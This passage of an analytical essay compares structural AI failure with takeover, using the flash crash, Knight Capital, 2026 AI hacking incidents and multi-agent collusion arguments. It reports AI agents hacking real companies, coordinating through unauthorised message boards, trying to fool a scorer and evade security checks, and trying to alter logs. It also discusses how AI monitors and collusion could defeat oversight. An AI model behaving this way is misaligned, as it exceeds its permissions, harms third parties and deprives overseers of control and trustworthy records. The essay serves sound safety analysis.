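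In April 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders that one intends to cancel. The 2010 report had not mentioned him. The CFTC now said he was significantly responsible for an imbalance between buy and sell orders, which it called one of the conditions that led to the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to the time he had already spent in custody and a year of home confinement.

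Sarao's conviction established that he broke the law, but not how much of the crash he caused. He used similar methods on many other days without causing a crash. The mutual fund company may well have contributed more, but it broke no comparable rule. A court can officially blame one person for a failure without showing that what they did was enough to cause it.

The two agencies published preliminary findings 12 days after the crash and final ones after almost five months, according to the dates in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). The charges against Sarao took almost five years. Investigators could take this long because prices had recovered and the institutions involved still existed. After an AI failure that people couldn't reverse, findings might be useless, or there might be nobody left to write them.

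The crash shows that responsibility can be spread across many parties in a failure that lasts minutes, even if the conditions for it took much longer to develop, as in Critch's flash war.

### Knight Capital

A failure at the trading firm Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 was about as fast as the flash crash, but one firm was clearly responsible. A technician installing new software missed one of Knight's eight servers. When the market opened, that server ran code Knight no longer used and sent out a large number of unintended orders. In about 45 minutes the firm made more than 4 million trades and lost over $460 million. It needed a rescue within days, and another company acquired it the following year.

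It was clear which firm was at fault, because the orders came from Knight's own server and Knight bore most of the loss. An SEC rule required brokers with direct market access to have controls that would prevent such an event. In 2013 the SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking this rule, without having to decide how much each employee had contributed to the failure.

Several people at Knight besides the technician contributed to the loss. Somebody had left the old code in place, and somebody had reused a setting that could activate it. Knight had no written procedure for a second person to check the installation. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that referred to the error, but nobody acted on them. Probably none of these mistakes would have caused the loss by itself.

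Like the flash crash, Knight's failure had many contributors, and no single act was enough to cause it. But people could agree on whom to blame, because a rule made those inside the firm answerable. The rule existed before the failure, so it didn't matter that the failure took only 45 minutes. Knight was an easy case because it had mostly harmed itself. If most of the loss had fallen on other firms, the firms might have argued about whose controls should have stopped it.

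### A race in which everyone has an excuse

Marius Hobbhahn's *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025) describes a failure in which no such boundary exists. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. He calls the story his median scenario for a catastrophe, though he thinks AI development could also go very well. His earlier default was something like Christiano's account, with more scheming early on. In the newer story, the catastrophe is messier and harder to blame on any one thing.

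The scenario begins with transformative AI, which is roughly AI that can replace top researchers and then do most other intellectual work. Superintelligence follows 6 months to 3 years later. Developers can align transformative AI well enough to get a great deal of useful work from it, but they don't know how to align superintelligence. This combination is dangerous because if alignment failed earlier, the systems would be less useful and people would have less reason to race.

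The systems sometimes deceive their users or try to switch off their safeguards, and some accidents cost lives. But the benefits clearly exceed the harms, and developers compare the accidents to those of self-driving cars. Hobbhahn thinks the developers are right about these early systems. The danger comes from the more capable systems that follow, and developers deploy each one because the safeguards seem good enough.

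At least three developers are within six months of one another in capability. Researchers move between them, details leak, and competitors adopt each improvement within a few months. The companies' leaders know they are in a race and need investors to pay for more computing power, so none is likely to pause alone. Governments have passed no major law on the safety of the most advanced models. The armed forces and intelligence agencies are closely involved but have not taken over. They and the companies each have partial control, and neither side is sure who is responsible for what.

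Then several dangers become serious at about the same time. Two countries might go to war over AI, or a malicious group might use it to cause a pandemic. A company, a country or a misaligned AI system might become powerful enough to seize control. At least one of these happens and causes an irreversible catastrophe. Hobbhahn compares the mood to the Cold War combined with the confusion at the start of the First World War, and says he can't predict which danger will come first.

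Everyone involved has an excuse. One person will say "my hands were bound because the other country was racing", and another will say that the military wouldn't have let them stop. According to Hobbhahn, people are partly right about their incentives, but they also reason in self-serving ways under great pressure and uncertainty, and it is hard to tell how much anyone contributed to the failure.

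Everyone's conduct is understandable, but they may still be to blame. Thompson would still ask what each of them could have done. People in a race often answer that somebody else would have done the same thing anyway, but this answer is weaker when the race is short. If the leading developer stopped and its nearest rival needed six months to catch up, a 30-year process would take less than 2 per cent longer. Hobbhahn's story would take a sixth longer in its slowest version and twice as long in its fastest.

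The delay would be shorter if rivals had already learned the leader's methods, and it would help only if people used the time well. Still, the leader has less of an excuse when a failure is compressed, though probably also more fear of stopping.

In several of Hobbhahn's endings, someone is clearly to blame for the final step. If a company seizes power, the company is responsible for that, even if a dozen others helped create the conditions. If a misaligned AI system seizes control, the ending is a takeover, although the people who raced to build the system also share responsibility for it. Diffuse responsibility among people can precede either a structural failure or a takeover, so it doesn't tell us which one occurred. *AI 2027* has both a scheming AI and a committee that votes 6–4 to keep using it, so six people share responsibility for that decision.

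Hobbhahn says that only a tiny fraction of the population has any influence over AI in his story, namely people who work at AI companies or in certain parts of the government and the armed forces. Everyone else watches in frustration. Far fewer people therefore contribute to the outcome than in the slower account by Kulveit and colleagues, in which ordinary people contribute through what they buy, whom they hire and how they vote.

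With so few people involved, a historian could list their names and most of their important decisions. But those people would still disagree about blame, because each would use someone else's actions as an excuse. Within one country, a court or regulator could reject these excuses and hold a company responsible for its own part, as the SEC did with Knight. No institution has comparable authority over both the United States and China, so blame between them could remain unsettled even if only two people had made the decisions.

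A commenter on the essay objected that a transition this slow would probably include a serious accident, which would change how people behaved. He thought dozens of deaths in one incident might be enough. Hobbhahn replied that even severe loss of life might look small beside the benefits of AI at the time. An accident may change behavior more if everyone knows who is responsible for it. In a group of much smaller incidents in 2026, developers and a contractor divided the responsibility.

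### The Irregular tests

Irregular, an Israeli company, tests how well new AI models can carry out cyberattacks, so that developers can prepare safeguards before release. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google entered the systems of real companies during its tests. The models had internet access that nobody had meant to give them, whereas in the Hugging Face incident that July, OpenAI's models had broken out of a closed test environment.

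Meta's spokesperson blamed the incident on "a misconfiguration by Irregular", the contractor, as Gold reports in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. OpenAI also referred to a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports Google's explanation that the model misidentified the companies as authorised targets, stopped once it identified them as real, and caused no damage. Google did not regard this as misalignment. It had informed the three companies and worked with Irregular to change the tests. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds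 that Google saw no need to announce the incident, because its safety checks had worked as intended.

Anthropic accepted more of the responsibility. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it described a misunderstanding with Irregular about internet access, and said that better checks by either company could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Many factors had contributed, but Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That commitment covers the fixes, but not blame for the incidents or payment for the damage.

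In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular attributes the main incident to "human oversight". The business it had invented for the test turned out to have the same name as a real website. Irregular also pointed out that the real site lacked several common security practices, and it promised to agree more clearly with customers on each test's setup. In November its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Irregular usually has two or three days to complete such an evaluation.

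Outside experts were less forgiving. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said that preventing internet access was a matter of "basic control measures". The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, found that Irregular's account implied three incompatible explanations for the matching name: a faulty process, an unavoidable limitation, and a website that might have appeared after Irregular designed the test. He also criticised Irregular for not giving dates or naming people for the corrective measures, so an outsider couldn't check whether anyone had carried them out.

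Several parties contributed to these incidents, though fewer than to the flash crash. Irregular set up the environment, and the developers shaped the models' behavior through training, told them what to do, and monitored the tests. Internet access alone was not enough to cause the incidents, since Irregular says they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Better monitoring by Irregular or the developers might have prevented most of the harm.

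Matthias's responsibility gap applies to only part of what happened. Leaving internet access open was an ordinary, foreseeable mistake. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* argues that researchers pay too little attention to failures like this, in which people are careless and the AI needn't be especially capable. But the developers had less control over how the models reacted. In all four runs of one Anthropic test, the model recognised that it had reached a real system and continued anyway. A newer Anthropic model stopped in a different test. Anthropic trained both and presumably did not want the first to continue, so there may be a small gap between what a developer intends and what it can fairly be held responsible for.

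By November all the parties had come to accept that the environment was set up wrongly, and Irregular's chief executive had acknowledged his company's error. That is more agreement than one would expect from Hobbhahn's story. But this was a small matter between companies that wanted to keep working together, and nobody was accusing a foreign rival.

Even so, it took months. The earliest known incidents were in April, and Anthropic found its three only in late July, after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Google's case became public in September, and Lahav made his remarks in November, more than six months after the first incident. In the fastest version of Hobbhahn's story, the transition from transformative AI to superintelligence would have been over by then.

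The legal questions took longer still. When The Record asked in August, Irregular and three of the developers would not say whether the affected organisations were considering legal action, or whether the police had contacted them. Assaf Gilead argued in a 2026 commentary in the Israeli newspaper Globes that, without binding rules, the large technology companies decide for themselves when and how to report dangerous failures. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident and dozens of others, blaming a company culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Such cases often take years to resolve.

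Companies could settle some of this in advance. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* notes that testing contracts usually cover the details of a particular engagement, such as which systems the tester may attack, and assume that the environment works as both sides believe. They cover much less of the underlying infrastructure, which the customer depends on but often can't inspect. A contract could specify who must check that infrastructure and who pays if it fails. A regulator could go further and make the developer responsible for whatever its model does in any test, whoever runs it, much as the SEC's rule made Knight responsible for its orders. The developer might then recover its costs from the contractor, but the people harmed would not have to wait for the two to agree.

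## Whether many AI systems acting together amount to a villain

A catastrophe has a villain only if some actor both intended it and could have brought it about. Several governments could end civilisation but do not want to, and some people have wanted it to end but lacked the means. A structural failure can involve both kinds of actor, as well as people who share the blame for it, and still have no villain.

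Applying this definition requires deciding what counts as an actor. A thousand AI systems may each be too weak to take control of anything but strong enough to do so together. If they also pursue a common aim, it seems natural to count them as one actor, as we do with an army, and the failure then has a villain. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites a 2025 warning by Hammond and colleagues that groups of AI agents might develop dangerous goals or abilities that no single member has. When a failure unfolds in only a few years, much depends on how quickly separate systems can begin to act as one.

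### Four ways to act as one

A developer can run thousands of copies of the same model. In the same situation, the copies will tend to do the same thing, whether or not they know about one another. This correlated action needs no preparation, because the copies are alike from the start.

Correlated action can also occur among systems with different designs if they have the same incentive. Trading programs from rival firms may all sell when prices fall, because selling limits their owners' losses. This takes as long as each system needs to respond to the incentive, which may be less than a second for a trading program, or weeks for a model that has to learn the incentive through training.

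AI systems that exchange messages can divide up work, warn one another of problems and replace a member that fails. To coordinate in this way, they need a communication channel, some reason to rely on the messages they receive, and time to organise themselves.

Finally, systems may coordinate without exchanging messages, by reasoning about each other's reasoning. Suppose two copies of a program must each choose whether to cooperate with the other or betray it. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A copy that knows it is facing a copy may conclude that the other will make the same choice. It would then expect 3 points from cooperating and 1 from betraying, so it would cooperate. Some decision theorists reject this reasoning because neither copy's choice causes the other's. Systems with different designs would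 need another way to predict each other, such as reading each other's code.

| How systems come to act as one | Kind of action | What they need | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | Correlated | Similar situations | None |
| Shared incentive | Correlated | The same behaviour has to pay | Under a second to months |
| Communication | Coordinated | A channel and some trust | Hours to days, judging by events in 2026 |
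| Reasoning about each other | Coordinated | The ability to predict other systems | Very little, once they have the ability |

A failure lasting only a few months leaves time for all four. It may even make copies more likely, because few developers would probably stay near the frontier during a very fast takeoff, and much of the world might then depend on the same few models.

AI systems whose actions are merely correlated don't amount to much of a villain. If one model of car has faulty brakes, thousands of cars may crash on the same icy morning, but repairing one won't change how the others behave. A coordinated group can respond to interference. If one member stops, another may take over its work, and if one route is closed, the group may look for another. Intending a result partly means continuing to aim at it as circumstances change, and a coordinated group can do this even if none of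 its members could alone.

### Failure that looks like agreement

People often ask several AI systems to check the same work, but the systems may miss the same errors. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes a study of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The overlap was greatest among the largest and most accurate models, and choosing models from different companies did not remove it.

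An invented example shows how much protection this can remove. Suppose three AI reviewers each miss 10 per cent of the faults in a design. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1 per cent of faults get past all three. But if half of the faults each reviewer misses are missed by all three, about 5 per cent get past them, fifty times as many. Adding another hundred similar reviewers would barely help, because they would miss most of those same faults.

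A supervisor sees only that the reviewers approved the design. They may have approved it because it is sound, because they share a blind spot, or because they are colluding. Gradient Institute warns that correlated failure can be indistinguishable from real agreement. So even for a single decision, let alone a collapsing economy, there is some support for the claim that structural failure and takeover look alike.

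Cutting the connection between the systems can help distinguish collusion from a shared blind spot. If the systems were colluding through messages, they should start to disagree, whereas a shared blind spot would remain. The test is imperfect because systems that coordinate by reasoning about each other might also keep agreeing. A different method, such as human review or a fixed rule, would help more with the blind spot.

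Correlation can also make bad behaviour start suddenly. Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that a model can be dangerous if it behaves well in most situations but badly in a particular kind. It doesn't need a hidden goal that it pursues everywhere, as many accounts of takeover assume. Thousands of copies might meet such a situation at once, perhaps because they all work on the same company's code, or one copy might pass the behaviour on to others. Evidence that a model has no lasting secret goal wouldn't rule this out. Anderson considers such failures less dangerous than coordinated scheming but thinks developers underestimate them. Christiano's cascade of automation failures could begin this way.

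### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, makes the strongest case that AI systems would together amount to a villain once they are capable enough. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he imagines twenty superintelligent systems with different goals sharing the world with humanity. He thinks the obvious outcome is that the systems cooperate with one another but not with people.

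Fighting would destroy resources the systems could otherwise use, so they could all gain from a deal. The usual obstacle is that each side fears the other will break its promise. Superintelligent systems might overcome this by examining each other's code. They could also build a new system together, whose code visibly commits it to dividing everything as agreed. Yudkowsky argues that people couldn't join this arrangement because they can't reason reliably about the code of a superintelligence.

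He applies the same argument to plans in which AI systems check one another. Suppose one system designs a machine and a second inspects it. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the inspector wants paperclips. The designer could commit itself to sharing the universe with any inspector that approves a harmful design. If the inspector can verify this commitment, it has a reason to approve the design, although the two want different things and may never have discussed it.

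The argument doesn't require the systems to hate people, or even to gain much by excluding them. If twenty systems divide the world equally, each gets 5 per cent. If humanity gets an equal share too, each system still gets about 4.8 per cent. People lose their share because they can't enforce a claim to it. This suggests a weakness in the argument, because one or two systems that cared about people could insist on a share for them, and the others would lose little. Yudkowsky would reply that we don't know how to build even one such system.

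If he is right, the twenty systems meet both conditions for a villain, because they intend to take control and are able to do so together. It makes little difference whether one developer or twenty competing firms built them, so a multipolar world would not protect people from a takeover.

Competition could also lead to a takeover by a single AI. In a comment under Christiano's essay, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, suggests that AI-run companies could merge far more easily than human ones, because AI systems can combine their goals or become copies of one another. Some countries would try to forbid this. Others would allow it to gain an economic advantage, until a single AI ran the whole economy and turned on people. Christiano thought this would worsen the risks he had described, while Wei Dai considered it a separate problem. Wei Dai's story is relevant to speed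 because it starts with competition between countries and ends with a treacherous turn, and because each merger removes some of the delay of negotiating between companies.

Yudkowsky's argument applies only to very capable systems, since he says human-level intelligence isn't enough for the kind of verification that the designer and the inspector rely on. Even a superintelligence might struggle with it, because today's models consist of billions of numbers that nobody can read like an ordinary program, and a system would have to show that the code on display is the code it is running. Without such proof, rivals would have good reason to attack first. A structural failure caused by systems of roughly human ability could therefore unfold completely before any such coalition was possible. But a takeoff of a few months would leave little time between human-level systems and ones able to form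 a coalition, and people might face the coalition while still dealing with the earlier damage.

### Drexler's reply

The nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler thinks people can prevent AI systems from acting together against them by choosing how they use AI. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of services that each do a limited task, such as designing a part or testing a design. A system can be superhuman at such a task without having broader goals. *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022) argues that even superintelligent systems would not collude by default if people kept them sufficiently different and separate.

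To collude, systems have to recognise a shared opportunity, settle on a plan and trust each other to keep quiet. This is harder when there are many systems with different training, knowledge and tasks, when they have few chances to communicate, and when some are rewarded for exposing faults in the others' work. A system that considers deceiving people can't be sure which of the others would join in, and any one of them could reveal the plan.

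Suppose each system in a conspiracy has a 10 per cent chance of exposing it. If 20 systems decide independently, the conspiracy stays secret about 12 per cent of the time. With 100 independent systems, that falls to about 0.003 per cent. But if the 100 systems are copies that always make the same choice, the conspiracy stays secret 90 per cent of the time, as it would with one system. Drexler's argument therefore depends more on how different the systems are than on how many there are, and the study of shared errors suggests that even models from different companies are more alike than one might hope.

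Experiments so far lend some support to both sides. Anderson describes a test in which Anthropic gave several Claude agents conflicting goals for the same body of code. The agents tried to shut one another down rather than strike a deal, and some resorted to increasingly aggressive sabotage. But in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation of rival vending-machine businesses, Claude models formed illegal cartels with their competitors. Anthropic attributed this to particular kinds of training, and the cartels disappeared when it trained a later model without those kinds. Neither test involved anything like a superintelligence, but they suggest that AI systems with different goals may either fight or collude.

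Developers also have strong reasons to make their systems work well together. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that a group of Claude agents outperformed a single one by about 90 per cent on Anthropic's internal test of research ability. It expects developers to stop assigning fixed roles by hand and train models to start and coordinate as many copies as a task needs. Such a group would be the opposite of what Drexler recommends. His reply shows that people could keep AI systems from colluding, but in a race they may not accept the disadvantages of doing so.

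### The message board

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They had already found a way to communicate with each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

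OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It had started tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task of obtaining a hidden piece of data by exploiting one particular flaw, but for some tasks this was impossible. According to OpenAI's August technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

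Late on 8 July, an agent with one of the impossible tasks left a message asking others for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents coordinated by giving each other assignments, sharing tools, and agreeing on ways to claim a job or put one on hold. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments made while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work traceable to it. Other agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might help the rest. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to data, another objected on ethical grounds, and the first dropped the idea.

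The agents coordinated, but correlation between them made this easier. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of a single research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. They also had similar tasks and so a similar incentive to cheat. Some of their ways of organising themselves also seem to have come from their shared design. For example, two agents set up personal mailboxes about five hours apart, apparently without the second knowing about the first. Their similarity may explain why so many agents answered the first request for help and why they agreed so quickly on how to work together.

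Their aim was narrow. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had already found a way to work out the correct answers to their tasks, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. As far as the investigators could tell, this check didn't exist, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

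An AI model sorted the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computing resources or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
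| Restarting the software under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. When the model was limited to one main motive per agent, it listed the scorer for about 60 and solutions or earlier records for about 30. OpenAI gives a somewhat different account, in which the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Stealing an answer lets an agent cheat on one test, but learning to fool the scorer could let it hide its cheating on many. Neither account describes the agents trying to take power over people, and Wijk and colleagues report no such aim.

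Their evidence has limits. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential information from the report, though the investigators said they had noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They didn't catch the model lying but could not rule it out.

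### What the agents did not do

Drexler's argument relies on at least one system breaking with the others. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to warn people about the cheating or the attack. They found none, though three to six considered it. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and didn't take part, but it didn't report the others.

If each of 1,300 independent agents had even a 1 per cent chance of raising the alarm, the chance that none would is about 2 in a million. Either the chance was far lower or the agents' choices were not independent, and probably both. The agents were nearly all copies of one model, and Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, which left out many agents that might have objected.

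The agents also influenced one another. Many recognised that the attack was outside their instructions, and one reasoned, as a person in a crowd might, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Among the 533 agents using the board during the main part of the attack, the share taking part rose from about a fifth to over 90 per cent once the others could see that it was working.

The incident shows that giving each system its own task and intending to isolate it isn't enough to stop the systems from cooperating. It doesn't refute Drexler, because he recommends systems with different designs, different tasks and few opportunities to communicate, and OpenAI's setup was almost the opposite. It doesn't confirm Yudkowsky's argument either, because the agents were far from superintelligent and their goals did not conflict much. They cooperated through ordinary messages, and no agent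 had to prove anything about its code.

### The incident as a structural accident

Many people described the incident as an accident before the investigators published their findings on motive. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

OpenAI's later account also contains much of what one expects in a structural failure. In May, OpenAI unintentionally gave some agents impossible training tasks, which required files the agents couldn't reach. Those agents began leaving each other notes, and some gained internet access they weren't supposed to have. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert found that agents in a test were using an improvised message board, and advised that the test didn't need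 to stop. After the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, OpenAI fixed the faults it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet understand that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

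Training had meanwhile strengthened the behaviour, which could happen without anyone at OpenAI intending it. OpenAI teaches its models to work together through an approved tool, and believes they extended this habit to unapproved channels. Some agents earned rewards after going beyond what their tasks allowed. During one of the training runs that produced the research model, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as passing on data that agents were not meant to share, rose sharply.

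In later experiments with the same test, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. This supports the view that the behavior came partly from how people had set up the test, and not only from the models.

Anyone who calls the incident an accident still has to explain why the agents recruited other agents and carried on after recognising that what they were doing was wrong. On 6 July OpenAI erased the agents' earlier messages by replacing the system that held them, and within two days agents had set up new message boards. Many agents also tried to get past automated security checks, and about a fifth showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned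 with the goals of their assigned tasks. Impossible tasks and missed warnings alone don't explain why the agents responded with an attack.

### The incident as a small takeover

One could instead call it a small takeover. Hundreds of AI systems worked together to gain control of computers that nobody had meant to give them, knowingly defying their instructions. They had leaders of a sort, divided the work and accepted individual losses for the good of the group. If their goal had been to control something more important than a test score, they would already have had much of the organisation they needed.

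The agents' lack of ambition counts against this description. They were trying to pass a test, and the agent that had handed out many of the assignments seems to have stopped pursuing Hugging Face when the break-in turned up nothing useful. They tried to deceive automated checks but made little effort to deceive people. Early on 12 July many agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at once, probably because some outside process ended them. The next day Hugging Face locked out those that remained. Some noticed that their access no longer worked and simply waited or told the others. A takeover, as defined here, leaves people unable to regain control, but at Hugging Face they regained it within days.

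Anderson gives three reasons why later swarms might have more ambitious goals. First, an agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to need help and so look for allies. Second, group members with ambitious goals have more reason to spread them. Third, when people shut groups down, the persistent and secretive ones are the most likely to survive. The July agents fit the first reason fairly well, since they mostly sought out others after getting stuck. They don't fit the second, because the group kept its narrow goal throughout. Anderson calls the evidence mixed, and a few days may be too short to see a group's goals change.

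The agents intended the break-in and were able to carry it out together, so as a group they meet both conditions for being its villain, even though OpenAI's decisions made it possible. They meet neither condition for a loss of human control over society. If a later group broke into systems to improve its test scores and caused a wider collapse, it would have intended the break-ins but not the collapse. The collapse would have no villain in the strict sense, although people watching it might find that hard to believe.

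### Later evidence

The investigation covered events only up to 13 July. After that date, another set of agents found the same message board and adopted some of the first group's methods. Wijk and colleagues noticed this but did not study it.

Kilo, a software company that sells AI tools, describes similar behaviour in a second swarm of 3,700 OpenAI agents, which shared answers during a test of their ability to look things up online. Kilo says OpenAI traced this to training that had rewarded agents for finding ways to share information. Because this is a second-hand report on a vendor's blog, it deserves less weight than the published investigations. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported in August that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had coordinated across separate test runs. Anderson considers that case less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but it involved a different developer,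 so the problem probably isn't limited to OpenAI.

The July incident also suggests how long each part of such a failure can take. Agents first left notes for one another in May, and training and missed warnings led up to the attack over about two months. The attack reached its height less than three days after the first message on the main board. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. Staff therefore had weeks to notice that the models were learning to work together without permission, but once the agents had a common project, the attack was over before the company knew about it.

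## Which causes and remedies still separate the two kinds of failure

The last days of a catastrophe may not reveal what kind of failure it was. Asking what would have prevented it is often more informative. We can imagine the same history with a single change and judge whether it would still have ended badly. Each change in the table below is in place before the trouble begins.

| Imagined change | Pure structural failure | Pure takeover |
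|---|---|---|
| Every AI system does what its owner wants | Still happens | Does not happen |
| One system or company disappears | Still happens, because another takes its place | Does not happen, if the right one disappears |
| Competition becomes much weaker | Does not happen | Still happens |

Few detailed stories fit entirely in either column. In *AI 2027*, the committee keeps using Agent-4 partly because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Without that rival, the committee might well have ordered more tests, so weaker competition could have prevented a takeover.

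Removing one system is a poor test when many act together, because the result depends on whether "one system" means a copy or a model. Stopping one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have changed little, since others could have taken over its work. But nearly all the attackers were copies of a single research model, and without that model there would have been few attackers.

The tests can also mislead when a catastrophe has two sufficient causes. Suppose misaligned systems would have seized power in March, and competition would have left people powerless by December anyway. Both problems are real, but fixing only one would not have prevented the loss of control. Aligning the systems would only have delayed it until December, and weakening the competition would not have stopped the coup.

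### Where an aligned company would go wrong

In Critch's Production Web, automated companies compete until they have used up what people need to live. Critch presents this as a failure of the economy as a whole. In the comments on Critch's 2021 post, Christiano asked at what point a company aligned with its shareholders would use its resources against them.

Christiano agreed that competition would make aligned companies automate, trade with one another and produce as efficiently as they could, but he argued that it wouldn't determine what happens to the proceeds. People also work and save under competitive pressure, then spend the money on things they want. An aligned AI chief executive would explain the danger to a worried board and ask for its help. If oxygen ran short, the executive would try as hard to secure oxygen as electricity. The companies in the story do neither, so Christiano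 thought they were simply misaligned. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, raised the same objection.

Critch answered by describing how a board might lose control. At first, an automated chief executive meets regularly with its board, which corrects its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without meeting first. The system may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Each company's board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement, and Critch suggests that antitrust law may be one obstacle. The system follows its instructions at every step, while the company becomes less and less aligned with people.

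Christiano disagreed that such a system was nearly aligned. In his view, a system that keeps its owners content with each decision while drifting from what they really want is a central example of what alignment researchers are trying to avoid.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "alignment". Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and warned against rounding 0.9999 up to 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. As an illustration, if each decision preserved 99.99 per cent of a company's alignment and nobody corrected the loss, about 37 per cent would remain after 10,000 decisions. Errors don't have to accumulate like this, because a system whose goal is to serve its owners has a reason to look for its own mistakes. Critch considered this but doubted that such self-correction would be enough for systems that were only roughly aligned.

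The two also disagreed about the remedy. Critch thought companies would work on alignment anyway, because they want their systems to follow instructions. He concluded that an additional researcher could achieve more by finding ways for companies and countries to strike bargains. Christiano replied that the companies in the story are already trying to make their systems do what they want, and failing, so better alignment methods would help directly.

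One commenter suggested that the dispute depended on how hard it is to check an AI system. If a single team can check it in a couple of days, a board that stops checking has mainly given in to competition, and an agreement among boards might be enough to fix the problem. If checking takes a large share of the effort that went into training the system, the system looks seriously misaligned.

Carl Shulman sided with Christiano. He argued that honest AI advisers would tell the leaders of the major powers that an uncontrolled race would kill them too. These governments already regulate companies for much weaker reasons. Shulman thought that reasonably good alignment between each system and its owner would eliminate most of the risk. Critch was less confident. In 2021 he gave personal estimates of a 10 per cent or higher chance that a race between cultures to give up control would cause human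 extinction this century, and at most about a 3 per cent chance of a takeover by a single power.

Christiano's question is about shareholders, and most people own few shares or none. Companies could serve their owners perfectly while everyone else lost their income and influence. In that case, competition would have done great harm without any misaligned AI, although a few people would still be in control.

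Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, thought the Production Web needed both misalignment and poor coordination. He thought each made the story much more plausible, and that removing or greatly reducing either would make it no longer very plausible. Critch agreed. The story therefore doesn't fit in either column of the table, because making every system do what its owner wants would probably prevent it, and so would much weaker competition. Shah's best guess was that technical researchers could do slightly more good by working on alignment, but he thought their own interests should matter more in the choice.

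### Disempowerment by obedient systems

Mowshowitz describes something closer to a pure structural failure, in which people could lose control to AI systems without any misalignment, disobedience, revolt or collusion. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he adds an assumption that he thinks the original paper leaves unstated, which is that owners will increasingly let AI systems act on their own because those who insist on directing them will lose to those who don't.

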